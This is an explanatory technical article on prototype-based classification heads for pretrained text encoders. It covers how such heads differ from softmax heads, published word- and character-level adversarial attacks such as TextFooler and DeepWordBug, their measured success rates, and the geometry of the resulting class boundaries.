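# Prototype layers in pretrained text encoders and their resistance to adversarial text

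## Text encoders, softmax heads and adversarial edits to text

A text classifier assigns text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Many classifiers have two parts. The encoder, a large neural network already trained on general text, turns the words into numbers. The head, a much smaller component, turns those numbers into a class. A prototype layer is one kind of head. It measures how far the text lies from each of a set of learned reference points, called prototypes, and bases the class on those distances. Training can keep each prototype close to real training texts, so a person can look up those texts and read them as an explanation of the decision. Some researchers hold that this design also makes a classifier harder to fool with small, deliberate changes in wording.

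### From a text to a class probability

The relevant encoders are BERT, BART and ELECTRA. Each splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, gives every token a starting vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that update each vector with information from the others. The base version of BERT has 12 layers, 110 million parameters and vectors with 768 entries. Each encoder's output is the embedding $e$, which is either one vector per token or a single vector for the whole text. *PROTOTEX* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) followed common practice to get a single vector for its baseline classifiers, using BERT's output at a special marker token that stands for the whole text and BART's output at the marker that closes the text.

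The ordinary head, or softmax head, is a linear layer followed by the softmax function. The linear layer multiplies the embedding by a matrix of weights and adds an offset, $z = We + b$. This gives one score per class, and these scores are the logits. Softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$\hat{y}_c = \frac{\exp(z_c)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k)}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes them add up to one. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to every logit does not change them. With two classes, the class with the larger logit gets a probability of 88% if the gap between the logits is 2 and 98% if it is 4, while a gap of 0 gives each class 50%. The model predicts the class with the largest logit. Fine-tuning on labelled examples fits the head and some or all of the encoder's layers to the task.

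### What an adversarial edit is

An adversarial edit is a small change to a text that aims to keep its meaning but flips the classifier's prediction from right to wrong. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a film review that opens "Ah man this movie was funny as hell, yet strange". The classifier, an older recurrent network, rated the review positive with 96.72% confidence. Changing only "funny" to "laughable" made it rate the review negative with 74.78% confidence.

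Converting the softmax probabilities back to logits shows how much one word changed the model's output. A probability of 96.72% for "positive" corresponds to a logit gap of about 3.4 in favour of that label, and a probability of 74.78% for "negative" corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 in the other direction. The swap therefore shifted the gap by about 4.5, in a review several sentences long that ends by recommending the film.

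Another of their examples uses closer synonyms than "laughable" and "funny". Replacing "nuclear" with "atomic" in a news item about South Korea changed the predicted label from science to world news. Whether an edit preserves meaning is a judgement, but attack algorithms need a computable criterion. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) requires the edited text $x'$ to change the prediction, $F(x') \neq F(x)$, and to keep a similarity score at or above a threshold, $\mathrm{Sim}(x, x') \geq \epsilon$. The score is the cosine similarity between sentence vectors from a separate network, the Universal Sentence Encoder.

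The standard attack on image classifiers is also hard to apply to text. It nudges every pixel slightly along the gradient (the direction in which the model's error grows fastest), but words can't be changed by small amounts, and a nudged word vector usually doesn't correspond to any word. Most text attacks therefore search by trying one discrete change after another and checking the model's output.

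### How five attacks choose a word and change it

Attackers with white-box access to a model have its architecture and parameters, so they can compute its gradients. With black-box access, they can only submit texts and see the model's predictions, usually with class probabilities. The main experiment on prototype heads uses the five attacks below, all of which work in the black-box setting.

TextFooler, an attack by Jin and colleagues, deletes each word in turn and ranks the words by how much each deletion lowers the correct class's score. Starting with the highest-ranked word, it tries up to 50 close synonyms of the same part of speech and discards any that push the sentence similarity below a threshold. If a synonym changes the prediction, the attack stops. Otherwise, it keeps the synonym that lowers the score most and moves on to the next word.

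The "laughable" example comes from probability weighted word saliency (PWWS), a method by Ren and colleagues. For each word, PWWS finds the synonym in WordNet, a lexical database, that most lowers the correct class's probability. It multiplies that drop by a weight based on how much the probability falls when an "unknown" token replaces the word, then makes the substitutions in order of the product, largest first.

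BAE (BERT-based adversarial examples; Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) ranks words by the effect of deleting them, as TextFooler does, but gets its replacements from a language model. It masks the chosen word, or inserts a mask beside it, and uses BERT to predict words that fit the gap. BERT can fill "the food was ..." with "bad" where the original had "good", so a similarity filter has to remove such predictions.

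The black-box attack in *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) first scores each sentence separately to find those that most influence the classifier's prediction, then ranks the words in those sentences by how much deleting each one changes the prediction. For each word, it generates five variants (a space inside the word, a dropped letter, two swapped letters, a look-alike character such as "0" for "o", and a word with a similar meaning) and keeps the one that most lowers the classifier's score for the correct class.

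DeepWordBug, introduced in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018), changes text only by misspelling words. It scores each token by how much the output changes when, for example, an "unknown" token replaces it. It then swaps two letters in the highest-scoring tokens, or substitutes, deletes or inserts one, turning "a special place in my heart" into "a special place in my herat". This worked against the word-level networks of 2018 because the misspelled words were not in their dictionaries. BERT instead splits an unfamiliar string into shorter fragments from its vocabulary, which also changes the embedding.

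The five attacks share a feature that matters more for prototype heads than their differences do. They all rank words by how much the model's output score changes, and in practice by how much the score of the correct class falls. Jin and colleagues tested how much this ranking contributes by picking words at random instead, while holding the share of changed words fixed. BERT's accuracy on AG News (news items in four classes) fell from 94.2% to 12.5% under the full attack, but only to 80.8% with random picks.

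These attacks depend on an informative score. If removing a word barely changes the probabilities, the word ranking becomes noise, and the attack may fail on a text even though a successful edit exists. A low success rate can therefore reflect either a poor search or a robust classifier.

### Measuring an attack

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts that an attack turns into errors. Older papers often report accuracy after the attack instead, but the success rate can be calculated from the accuracy before and after. For example, TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy from 94.2% to 12.5%, so its success rate was about 87%.

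The average percentage of words perturbed measures how much of the text the attack had to change to succeed, so a higher value is better for the defender. In the same AG News test, TextFooler changed 22% of the words, or nine to ten in an average item of 43. On IMDB film reviews, which average 215 words, it had to change 6.1%.

Neither measure shows whether the edits preserved the meaning. Garg and Ramakrishnan asked three annotators to label the sentiment of original and edited reviews. The annotators matched the true label on 90% to 96% of the originals, depending on the dataset, compared with 79% to 83% of TextFooler's edits and 84% to 85% of edits from the word-replacing version of BAE. Jin and colleagues had found a higher 92% agreement between the labels people gave to original and edited film reviews, though those edits targeted a weaker model. Any reported success rate therefore includes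 some texts that people would also label differently after the edit. This affects comparisons between two heads less than absolute figures, as long as the attack damages meaning about equally often against both.

The other distinction is which model the attacker queries. Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Text Classification*, the main study of prototype heads under text attack, run two kinds of test. In a direct attack, the algorithm queries the model under test and tailors its edits to that model's scores. For transferred perturbations, the experimenters take edits that already fooled other models, here fine-tuned versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, and apply them unchanged to the model under test. The study calls the first setting "targeted" and the second "static". Much of the attack literature, including Gao and colleagues, instead uses "targeted" to mean forcing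 one particular wrong class.

Direct attacks are a much harder test than transferred ones. When Jin and colleagues tested IMDB edits that had fooled one model on two others, those models still classified 75% to 90% of them correctly. A direct attack on the same dataset left none of the three models above 14% accuracy. A classifier can therefore do well on transferred edits just by making different mistakes from the models they were designed to fool.

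### How vulnerable encoders and language models are

Fine-tuned encoders with ordinary heads are easily fooled by direct attacks. Sourati and colleagues tested BART, BERT and ELECTRA with all layers frozen except the last. TextFooler succeeded on 77% to 89% of correctly classified AG News items and on at least 99% of IMDB reviews. BAE succeeded on only 15% to 25% of the AG News items, so the choice of attack can matter more than the choice of encoder. When the same team had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the AG News items without querying the classifiers, accuracy dropped by only 0.9 to 1.5 points, so the damage comes from searching for edits that fool the classifier rather than from rewording alone.

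Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, attacked the text encoder of CLIP, a model that places captions and images in a shared embedding space. They used the encoder to classify AG News items without training it on that task. With one well-chosen character changed in each item, accuracy was 44.5%. They then retrained the encoder to keep the embedding of an edited sentence close to that of the original, and accuracy under the same attack rose to 63.3%. This method changes the encoder itself, whereas a prototype layer leaves the encoder largely unchanged and alters what comes after it. The team used only character edits because word-level attacks often change the meaning of the text; they cite another group that found such changes in 56.5% of its own attacks.

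For large language models, the comparable figures are older and come only from transferred perturbations. A later version of the paper by Sourati and colleagues includes GPT-4o and Llama 3, both released in 2024, which were prompted to classify each text. The two models scored 99.4% and 93.6% on clean IMDB reviews, and between 82% and 94% on edited reviews, depending on the model and the attack. They did worse on Adversarial GLUE, a public benchmark of perturbed sentences that human reviewers had filtered. Both scored between 56% and 60% there, compared with 91% and 76% on ordinary sentences from the same sentiment dataset. Despite their size, the models were not immune to edits found on much smaller ones. But the experiment did not attack them directly, and both have long since had successors, so these results are a poor guide to the language models of 2026.

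### Where prototypes come from

The idea of classifying by prototype began in psychology. Eleanor Rosch argued in "Natural Categories" (1973) that membership in a category comes in degrees, with some members more central than others. On this view, people can recognise a pelican by its resemblance to a typical pelican, without using a definition.

Oscar Li, Hao Liu, Chaofan Chen and Cynthia Rudin turned this into a neural network for images in 2018. Their model compressed an image into an embedding, measured its distance to each of a set of learned prototypes, and fed the distances to a linear layer. ProtoPNet followed in 2019 and compared parts of images rather than whole images. These models were attractive because a doctor or a bird-watcher could see which stored example the model had matched, and the match was part of the computation rather than an explanation constructed afterwards.

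Text versions appeared from 2019 onwards. Das and colleagues combined the 2018 design with BERT and BART and trained the models to detect propaganda in sentences from news articles. Their best model matched BART with an ordinary head, at 0.75 on macro-F1 (an accuracy measure that gives both classes equal weight), so making the decisions readable did not lower the score on that task. They did not design the models to resist attacks. Interest in that came from work on images, where several groups had reported that prototype classifiers withstand noise better, and Sourati and colleagues asked whether the same is true for text.

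The narrow question is whether changing only the head makes a text classifier harder to fool. An edit to the text affects the head only by moving the embedding $e$, as when "laughable" replaces "funny". A head cannot undo that movement, but it can divide the embedding space so that fewer such movements end on the wrong side of a boundary. In experiments, the encoder may change too, because training a new head also adjusts any encoder layers left trainable, which in the main study include the last one. A prototype head might therefore help either because it draws better boundaries or because, when trained with it, the encoder's last layer learns to move the embedding less in response to edits.

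## How a prototype layer turns an embedding into a class

In a softmax head, the linear layer multiplies the embedding directly, so every entry of the embedding can raise or lower each class score. A prototype head first measures the distance from the embedding to each of $Q$ prototypes, then computes the class scores from those $Q$ distances alone.

### The forward pass

Sourati and colleagues describe the computation in a general form that most text systems follow with small changes. The encoder turns the text into an embedding $e$. The prototype layer then computes a distance from $e$ to each prototype $p_1, \dots, p_Q$, often the squared Euclidean distance, which adds up the squared differences between matching entries:

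$$d_k = \lVert e - p_k \rVert^2$$

Some systems next apply distance normalisation. They take the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $s$ of this one text's $Q$ distances and rescale each distance:

$$\tilde{d}_k = \frac{d_k - \mu}{s}$$

A linear layer then gives each class $c$ a logit, which is a weighted sum of the distances (normalised here, raw in other systems):

$$z_c = \sum_{k=1}^{Q} v_{ck}\, \tilde{d}_k$$

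Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, as in an ordinary classifier. A short distance means a close match, so a prototype that counts as evidence for a class normally has a negative weight $v_{ck}$ for that class.

The prototypes are model parameters, like the weights. They often start at random positions, and training adjusts them together with the weights and the trainable part of the encoder to reduce a combined loss. Because the prototypes lie in the same space as the embeddings, anyone can later rank the training texts by distance to a prototype and read the nearest ones.

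A prototype head still ends in a softmax, but its linear layer receives distances to the prototypes instead of the embedding itself. Sourati and colleagues write that their models use prototypes instead of "a traditional softmax layer", although their own forward pass ends in a softmax. In an ordinary classifier on BERT-base, the linear layer receives all 768 entries of the embedding, while in a head with 16 prototypes it receives 16 distances. An edit that moves the embedding without changing any of those distances can't change the prediction. Similarly, an edit can't change the prediction of an ordinary four-class softmax head if it leaves the four logits unchanged.

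Most of these linear layers also have no bias, the constant that an ordinary head adds to each logit. A bias would favour some classes regardless of the text, so part of the decision would bypass the prototypes. Das and colleagues set it to zero for that reason, and in early experiments with normalised distances they found that including it made no difference.

### A worked example

Take an embedding with two entries, $e = (1, 1)$, and three prototypes at $(0, 0)$, $(1, 3)$ and $(4, 0)$. The squared distances are 2, 4 and 10. Suppose the linear layer has the weights $(-1, -0.5, 0)$ for class A and $(0, 0, -1)$ for class B, so that closeness to either of the first two prototypes supports A and closeness to the third supports B. The logits are

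$$z_A = -1 \cdot 2 - 0.5 \cdot 4 = -4, \qquad z_B = -1 \cdot 10 = -10$$

The gap of 6 gives class A a probability of about 0.998.

Distance normalisation subtracts the mean of the three distances, 5.33, from each one and divides by their standard deviation, 3.40, which gives $-0.98$, $-0.39$ and $1.37$. The same weights now give logits of $1.18$ and $-1.37$, so the gap shrinks to 2.55 and the probability of A falls to about 0.93. This drop doesn't matter in itself, because training would fit the weights to the scale of the distances, and larger weights would restore the 0.998.

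The information that normalisation removes does matter. Suppose an edit to the text moves the embedding from $(1, 1)$ to $(1.5, 1)$. The squared distances become 3.25, 4.25 and 7.25. Without normalisation, the probability of A drops from 0.998 to 0.87. With normalisation, it stays at 0.93, because the edit halves both the differences between the distances and the standard deviation that divides them. An attack that ranks words by the fall in the score would get a clear signal from the unnormalised head and none from the normalised one.

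Yet the embedding has moved halfway to $(2, 1)$, the point equally far from all three prototypes. If it continues past that point in the same direction, the normalised head's output for A drops abruptly from 0.93 to 0.07. This direction is a special case, since most movements would change the normalised distances at least a little.

### Vector prototypes and tensor prototypes

Computing the distance between a text and a prototype requires both to have the same shape, and an encoder produces one vector per token. The simplest solution is to reduce the text to a single vector and make each prototype a vector of the same length. The alternative is to keep the whole grid of token vectors and make each prototype a grid as well, called a tensor prototype, with one row per token position. For a BERT-base model that accepts 512 tokens, a vector prototype has 768 entries and a tensor prototype has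 512 × 768, or 393,216.

ProtoTEx, the propaganda detector by Das and colleagues, takes its name from "prototype tensors", but the paper does not give their shape. The equations of Sourati and colleagues apply equally well to vectors and grids. The shape matters for an attack because a comparison between grids depends on each token's position.

In a toy example with one number per token, the text is 3, 0, 1 followed by an empty slot with the value 0, and the prototype has the same four values, so the distance between them is zero. Replacing the first word with one whose value is 0 changes one slot and gives a squared distance of 9. Inserting that word at the front instead shifts all the original words by one slot, which gives 0, 3, 0, 1 and a squared distance of 9 + 9 + 1 + 1 = 20. If the model averaged the words into one number before comparing, the insertion would move the average only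 from 1.33 to 1, a squared distance of 0.11.

Attacks can cause this kind of shift without adding a word. When a misspelling makes BERT split a familiar word into several fragments, every later token shifts by one or more positions. So in a grid comparison, a character edit near the start of a text could affect far more of the distance than a synonym in the same spot.

Two things limit this effect. The class depends on the relative distances, so a shift that lengthens all of them by the same amount cancels out under normalisation. The encoder also mixes information from the whole text into every token vector, so neighbouring rows of a real grid are more alike than those in the toy example. How much an insertion harms classification in practice therefore depends on how much the trained prototypes vary from one position to the next.

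### Whole texts, sentences and spans

Other systems avoid the grid by choosing or combining tokens before the comparison. *Proto-lm* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2023) lets the model learn which tokens to emphasise. A small layer gives each token a score, a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the weighted sum of the token vectors becomes the text's embedding. An inserted word then doesn't shift the other words, though it can take weight away from them.

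*Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models* (Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues, 2021) describes Proto-Trex, a design built on five different encoders. One version compares whole-text vectors, and a word-level version compares short groups of token vectors. The number of possible groups grows quickly with the length of the text, so the word-level version restricts them by either sliding a window along the text or using an attention layer to pick a few words. With groups of four, for example, the attention layer picks eight words, which leaves 70 combinations to compare. Attention favoured punctuation and very common words, and the sliding window was more accurate.

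Long reviews often mix praise and criticism. A reviewer may praise the food, complain about the waiter and conclude that the evening was a waste of money, and no single prototype text resembles the whole review. ProtoryNet, the system Hong, Baek and Wang introduce in *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory* (2020), therefore works sentence by sentence. It embeds each sentence with the Universal Sentence Encoder and matches it to the closest prototype, setting the similarities to all others to zero. This turns the review into a sequence of matched prototypes, called the "trajectory". An LSTM, a recurrent network, processes the trajectory in order, and a few further layers produce the class.

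In ProtoryNet, an edit can affect the predicted class only through the sentence that contains it. But each sentence is matched to only one prototype, so a small change in the sentence's embedding can switch the match and sharply change the LSTM's input. ProtoryNet also differs from the prototype head defined earlier because its final layers are non-linear. A prototype's contribution depends on what came before it in the review, so no fixed weight connects it to a class.

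*ProtoLens* (Wei and Zhu, 2025) compares prototypes with spans shorter than a sentence. It cuts the text into short runs of words and measures how similar each run is to a given prototype. A small network then fits bell-shaped curves to those similarities along the text, and the centre and width of the curve with the largest weight define a span. The encoder embeds that span on its own, and the similarity between the span and the prototype becomes one input to a logistic regression, which for two classes is equivalent to a linear layer with softmax. Each prototype gets its own span, so one might match "powerful emotions" in a film review while another matches a remark about the script. An edit outside a prototype's span leaves the similarity between them unchanged unless it alters where the span falls.

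### From distance to evidence

The systems also differ in how they convert a distance into the linear layer's input. ProtoTEx passes on normalised squared distances. Sourati and colleagues describe no normalisation step in the forward pass, but they report "transformed" distances that average almost exactly zero. Raw distances are never negative, so an average this close to zero probably means that they were centred. The reported spread is far below one, though, so the normalisation may not be the same as in ProtoTEx.

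Xie and colleagues invert the distance, so that a large number means a close match and evidence for a class has a positive weight. Friedrich and colleagues tried both the negative distance and the cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors and ignores their length. On Yelp restaurant reviews, cosine was more accurate for all five encoders, by 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points. ProtoLens also uses cosine, and divides the similarities by their root mean square. This fixes their scale but, unlike distance normalisation, does not subtract the average.

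ProtoryNet computes similarity as $\exp(-d/\psi^2)$ with $\psi^2 = 10$, which equals 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as distance increases. Wen and Rezapour (2025), in *A Transformer and Prototype-based Interpretable Model for Contextual Sarcasm Detection*, use nearly the same formula on the squared distance. They point out that a smaller constant in the denominator makes the similarity more sensitive to slight movements of the embedding, and suggest that a larger one could make the model more robust.

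The choice between raw distances and an exponential similarity affects how the head classifies texts that resemble nothing in the training data. In the worked example, an embedding at $(10, 10)$ has squared distances of 200, 130 and 136. The raw-distance head computes logits of $-265$ for A and $-136$ for B, so it gives B a probability of practically 1 even though the text is far from every prototype. With an exponential similarity, all three inputs are close to zero, so without a bias the logits are also close to zero and each class gets about 50%.

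### Which prototypes speak for which class

Sourati and colleagues start training without assigning prototypes to classes, and afterwards identify the class each prototype represents from the labels of its nearest training texts. Xie and colleagues instead assign every class the same number of prototypes in advance. The linear layer still connects every prototype to every class, so the assignment takes effect through the training losses, which pull texts towards prototypes of their own class.

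Das and colleagues gave ProtoTEx 19 prototypes for propaganda and a single negative prototype for everything else. They did so because propaganda has recognisable features, such as name-calling and exaggeration, while ordinary sentences share only the absence of those features. Without the negative prototype, a model could classify a sentence as ordinary only by how far it is from all the propaganda prototypes.

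Distance normalisation makes that route even harder, because subtracting the mean distance removes most of the information that a text is far from every prototype. This may be one reason a simpler version of ProtoTEx, which normalises its distances but has no negative prototype, reached a macro-F1 of only 0.62. The simpler version also follows a different training schedule, so the cause can't be determined from this comparison.

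The number of prototypes ranges from two, in the smallest heads that Sourati and colleagues trained, to more than a thousand in some runs of Proto-lm. When Xie and colleagues varied it with RoBERTa-large as the encoder, accuracy generally rose until about 1,000 prototypes and then levelled off. They connect this to the embedding's size of 1,024 entries. Geometry supports this, since the exact distances to 1,025 points in general position determine a point in 1,024 dimensions. A head with that many prototypes therefore keeps all the information in the embedding, while one with 20 loses nearly all of it.

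Sentiment classification can work with far fewer prototypes. Hong and colleagues started ProtoryNet with 200. On Amazon reviews, 92 of them were never the closest match for any sentence in the validation set, while one was the closest match for more than 40% of sentences. After removing the rarely used prototypes and retraining the later layers, they needed between 7 and 23 prototypes to keep the same accuracy, depending on the dataset.

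The linear layer multiplies each similarity by a weight, so the prototype closest to the input is not necessarily the most influential. Friedrich and colleagues give the example "I really like the good food and kind service here." One prototype, a stored review that describes a place as inviting with great food, has a similarity of 0.90 to this sentence and a weight of 1.21, so it contributes about 1.1 to the positive score. Another, which opens "Oliver Rocks!" and calls the place a hidden gem, has a similarity of only 0.52 but a weight of 8.07, so it contributes about 4.2. Someone who looked only at the nearest prototype would misunderstand why the model called the sentence positive.

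A decision can also depend on a single prototype. When Friedrich and colleagues removed the top prototype for each film review, the accuracy of their GPT-2 version fell from 84.6% to 49.9%, about the level of guessing. The version with SBERT, a form of BERT trained to produce sentence vectors, fell from 80.1% to 69.7%. They ran this test to confirm that the prototypes shown to users drive the decision, and the results support that. The results also suggest that an attacker could sometimes change the decision by disturbing the distance to one prototype.

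### Accuracy on unedited text

Any comparison of robustness depends on how accurate the two heads are before the attack. If a prototype head already misclassified more of the borderline texts, the attack success rate would exclude those texts, and the head could look more robust for that reason alone.

On propaganda detection, ProtoTEx matched BART-large overall and scored 0.64 on the propaganda class, against 0.65 for the ordinary head. Without distance normalisation, its macro-F1 fell from 0.75 to 0.69 and its score on the propaganda class fell from 0.64 to 0.56, only slightly better than a baseline that copies the labels of the nearest training texts (0.67 and 0.52).

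Das and colleagues introduced normalisation for a different purpose, to stop the prototypes from crowding around the same few examples. When they took the five training texts nearest to each of the 20 prototypes, they found 17 different texts without normalisation and 88 with it, out of a possible 100.

The table compares the accuracy of other prototype models with that of ordinary classifiers. Yelp and IMDB are sentiment tasks. In RTE and MNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. Both come from GLUE, a public collection of language-understanding tasks.

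| System | Encoder | Dataset | With prototypes (%) | Ordinary classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proto-lm | BERT-base | IMDB | 91.5 | 91.3 |
| Proto-lm | RoBERTa-large | IMDB | 95.8 | 95.6 |
| Proto-lm | BERT-large | RTE | 76.2 | 70.1 |
| Proto-lm | BART-large | MNLI | 89.3 | 90.2 |
| Proto-Trex | GPT-2, word level | Yelp | 95.3 | 93.8 |
| Proto-Trex | SBERT, whole text | Yelp | 93.6 | 94.9 |
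| Proto-Trex | CLIP, whole text | Yelp | 87.2 | 93.8 |
| ProtoryNet | Universal Sentence Encoder, fine-tuned | IMDB | 91.4 | 93.1 (DistilBERT) |
| ProtoLens | MPNet | IMDB | 90.3 | 84.6 |

Proto-lm comes closest to matching the ordinary classifier. On MNLI it scored 0.1 to 0.9 points lower with all five encoders, and on SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, it scored 0.1 to 0.4 points higher with all five. The gains on RTE were much larger, at 1.7 to 6.1 points. However, Xie and colleagues tuned their own model for each task but took most of their baseline figures from earlier papers, so some of those gains may come from the tuning.

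Proto-Trex had more mixed results. With whole-text vectors, it lost accuracy on all three of its datasets, by as much as 13 points for CLIP on detecting toxic comments. Friedrich and colleagues attribute part of the loss to a step that moves each learned prototype onto the nearest training text, so that people can read it, and then retrains only the final layer. The word-level version skips this step, and in most cases it roughly matched or beat the ordinary classifier. Its largest gain was 14 points, for BERT on film reviews. However, the ordinary BERT classifier scored only 61.5% there, while the smaller DistilBERT scored 79.6%, which suggests a problem with the BERT baseline.

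The advantage of ProtoLens over MPNet also warrants caution, because MPNet, a pretrained encoder like BERT, scored 84.6% on IMDB, below the 87.7% of a simple classifier that only counts words. Wei and Zhu report higher accuracy for ProtoLens than for every baseline they include, but their scores for ProtoryNet match those of its weaker version, in which the sentence encoder stays frozen. Hong and colleagues also trained a version with an adjustable encoder, which reached 91.4% on IMDB, higher than ProtoLens. Their DistilBERT classifier scored higher than ProtoLens on all five datasets that the two papers share, although the two teams may have prepared the data differently.

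Sourati and colleagues report that their prototype heads, at the best settings, did not lose performance on unperturbed text. This is consistent with the results for ProtoTEx and Proto-lm, which have the most similar heads.

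## When a prototype head draws different class boundaries from a softmax head

The boundary between two classes is the set of embeddings that get equal scores for both. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) argued in *Robust Classification with Convolutional Prototype Learning* that image networks are easy to fool because of their softmax layer, and proposed prototypes instead. If the shape of the boundaries explains this weakness, the two kinds of head should divide the embedding space differently. Whether they do depends on details such as whether the prototype head squares the distances between embeddings and prototypes. Several common versions can only draw boundaries that a softmax head can also draw.

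### One prototype per class

Suppose each class has one prototype and its logit is the negative squared distance. Expanding the square gives

$$z_c = -\lVert e - p_c \rVert^2 = -\lVert e \rVert^2 + 2\,p_c \cdot e - \lVert p_c \rVert^2$$

The first term is the same for every class, so it doesn't change the softmax output. The remaining terms form an ordinary linear layer with weights $2p_c$ and bias $-\lVert p_c \rVert^2$. The boundary between two classes is therefore a hyperplane, the many-dimensional version of a straight line, halfway between their prototypes. The prototype head and this linear layer give the same probabilities as well as the same predicted classes. Jake Snell, Kevin Swersky and Richard Zemel pointed this out in 2017 for prototypical networks, which learn new classes from a few examples. From here on, any algebra without a named source is newly derived from the published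 formulas.

The reverse also holds. A distance head gives the same probabilities for every text as an ordinary two-class head with weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ if its two prototypes are mirror images across that head's boundary and $p_A - p_B = (w_A - w_B)/2$. For $C$ classes, adding the same vector to every class's weights leaves the softmax output unchanged, and the weights fit a set of prototypes if this vector solves $C-1$ linear equations. In BERT-base the vector has 768 entries, so a solution almost always exists for up to 769 classes.

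So this prototype head and the softmax head can represent exactly the same classifiers. Training may still produce a different classifier for each head, because a loss that ties prototypes to training texts also restricts the weights. Any gain in robustness would then come from the training or from changes in the encoder, since the softmax head could have drawn the same boundaries.

### Several prototypes and raw squared distances

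Most text systems have more prototypes than classes. For two classes A and B, write $u_k = v_{Ak} - v_{Bk}$ for the difference between their weights on prototype $k$, and $U$ for the sum of these differences. With raw squared distances and no bias, the gap between the logits is

$$z_A - z_B = U \lVert e \rVert^2 - 2\Big(\sum_k u_k p_k\Big) \cdot e + \sum_k u_k \lVert p_k \rVert^2$$

If $U = 0$, the squared length of the embedding cancels and the boundary is a hyperplane. Otherwise the boundary is a sphere centred on $\sum_k u_k p_k / U$. For some weights the sphere contains no points, so one class scores higher than the other everywhere. A bias changes only the radius of the sphere or the position of the hyperplane.

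The number of prototypes does not affect this shape. A head with 64 prototypes separates two classes with a single sphere or hyperplane, just as a head with two does. In the earlier worked example, class A is the inside of a circle of radius about 8.9 centred at $(-7, 3)$, although no prototype lies near the centre.

This head is equivalent to a softmax head with one extra input, the squared length of the embedding. If all embeddings had the same length, the extra input would be constant and the boundaries would match those of a softmax head on every text. BERT's last layer rescales each token vector to a fixed length and then applies a learned scale and shift, so the lengths probably stay within a narrow range.

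Sourati and colleagues describe the number of prototypes as a key factor in mapping difficult data distributions. With squared distances, adding prototypes gives the head more freedom to place its boundaries when there are many classes, but never makes the boundary between two classes more complicated. For BERT-base, this freedom stops increasing at 770 prototypes, because the squared distance to any further prototype is a weighted sum of the squared distances to the first 770.

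### Normalised squared distances

Distance normalisation removes the sphere. Subtracting the mean $\mu$ of the text's squared distances gives

$$d_k - \mu = -2\,(p_k - \bar p) \cdot e + \lVert p_k \rVert^2 - \frac{1}{Q}\sum_j \lVert p_j \rVert^2$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the prototypes. The squared length of the embedding has cancelled. Dividing by the standard deviation $s$ and applying a linear layer without a bias gives

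$$z_c = \frac{a_c \cdot e + b_c}{s(e)}, \qquad a_c = -2\sum_k v_{ck}\,(p_k - \bar p)$$

where $b_c$ is the same for every text. All classes share the divisor $s(e)$, which is positive, so it can't change which logit is largest. The predicted class is that of an ordinary linear head with weights $a_c$ and bias $b_c$. On IMDB, which has two classes, a head with 64 prototypes would separate positive from negative reviews with one hyperplane.

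The heads differ in how many embedding directions can affect their predictions. The vectors $p_k - \bar p$ add up to zero, so they span at most $Q-1$ independent directions, and moving the embedding perpendicular to all of them changes neither the class nor the probabilities. An ordinary softmax head with $C$ classes responds to at most $C-1$ directions. The normalised head can generally reproduce the predictions of any softmax head if it has suitable prototypes and at least as many of them as classes, but it is more restricted with fewer.

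The divisor $s(e)$ acts as a temperature that varies with the text. It also limits confidence, because the squares of a text's $Q$ normalised distances add up to $Q$, which bounds the gaps between logits. In the worked example, the probability of 0.93 for class A is the highest possible for any embedding. Two heads with identical boundaries can therefore produce different scores, which matters for attacks whose edits are selected using those scores.

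This result depends on leaving out the bias. Normalisation does not divide a bias by $s(e)$, so adding one generally bends the hyperplane into a cone. Das and colleagues set the bias to zero, which also removed one source of curvature.

If the distances were centred but not divided by $s$, the probabilities would be those of an ordinary linear head, with or without a bias. The models of Sourati and colleagues fall into this case if their "transformed" distances are squared Euclidean distances that have only been centred.

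### What the ProtoTEx code computes

Das and colleagues write the distance in ProtoTEx as squared, but their published code does not square it. The analysis functions in *utils.py* on GitHub calculate plain Euclidean distances, then normalise each text's distances across all the prototypes, as in the formula above. They pass the result to the trained model's own linear layer to get predictions, so the model probably learned from unsquared distances too. Das and colleagues describe the code as written to reproduce the paper's results.

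Other details fit the equations. The user anubrata uploaded a trained model to Hugging Face as *prototex-acl2022*, and its file name includes "nobias" and "normed". The default settings in PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.instancenorm* include no learned shift, which could have acted as a bias. They add 0.00001 for numerical stability, but this can't change the predicted class.

The code also shows the shape of the prototypes. It flattens the encoder's whole grid of token vectors into one long vector and does the same with each prototype. A linear head on that input would have a separate weight for every entry at every token position, whereas the BART baseline reads only the vector at the closing token. The prototype model and the baseline therefore differ in both the head and the embedding.

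If the head uses plain distances instead of squared distances, the squared length of the embedding no longer cancels. With two prototypes, the points whose distances to them differ by a constant form a hyperbola, and the points whose distances add up to a constant form an ellipse. With more prototypes, the boundary can break into several pieces.

Put four prototypes on a line at 0, 2, 4 and 6, and suppose the texts near them belong to classes A, B, A and B. A softmax head can cut the line only once, and so can a head with normalised squared distances. Raw squared distances allow two cuts, because the gap between the logits is a quadratic function of the position. The task needs three. Plain distances can do it, with weight differences $u = (-0.5, 1, -1, 0.5)$:

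| Position on the line | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap $z_A - z_B$ from plain distances | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

These weight differences sum to zero, so centring doesn't change the gaps, and dividing by $s$ keeps their signs. The ProtoTEx code could therefore draw this boundary, but the version described in the paper could not. More generally, a 1986 theorem by Charles Micchelli implies that a linear layer on plain distances can produce any chosen score at each of a set of distinct prototypes.

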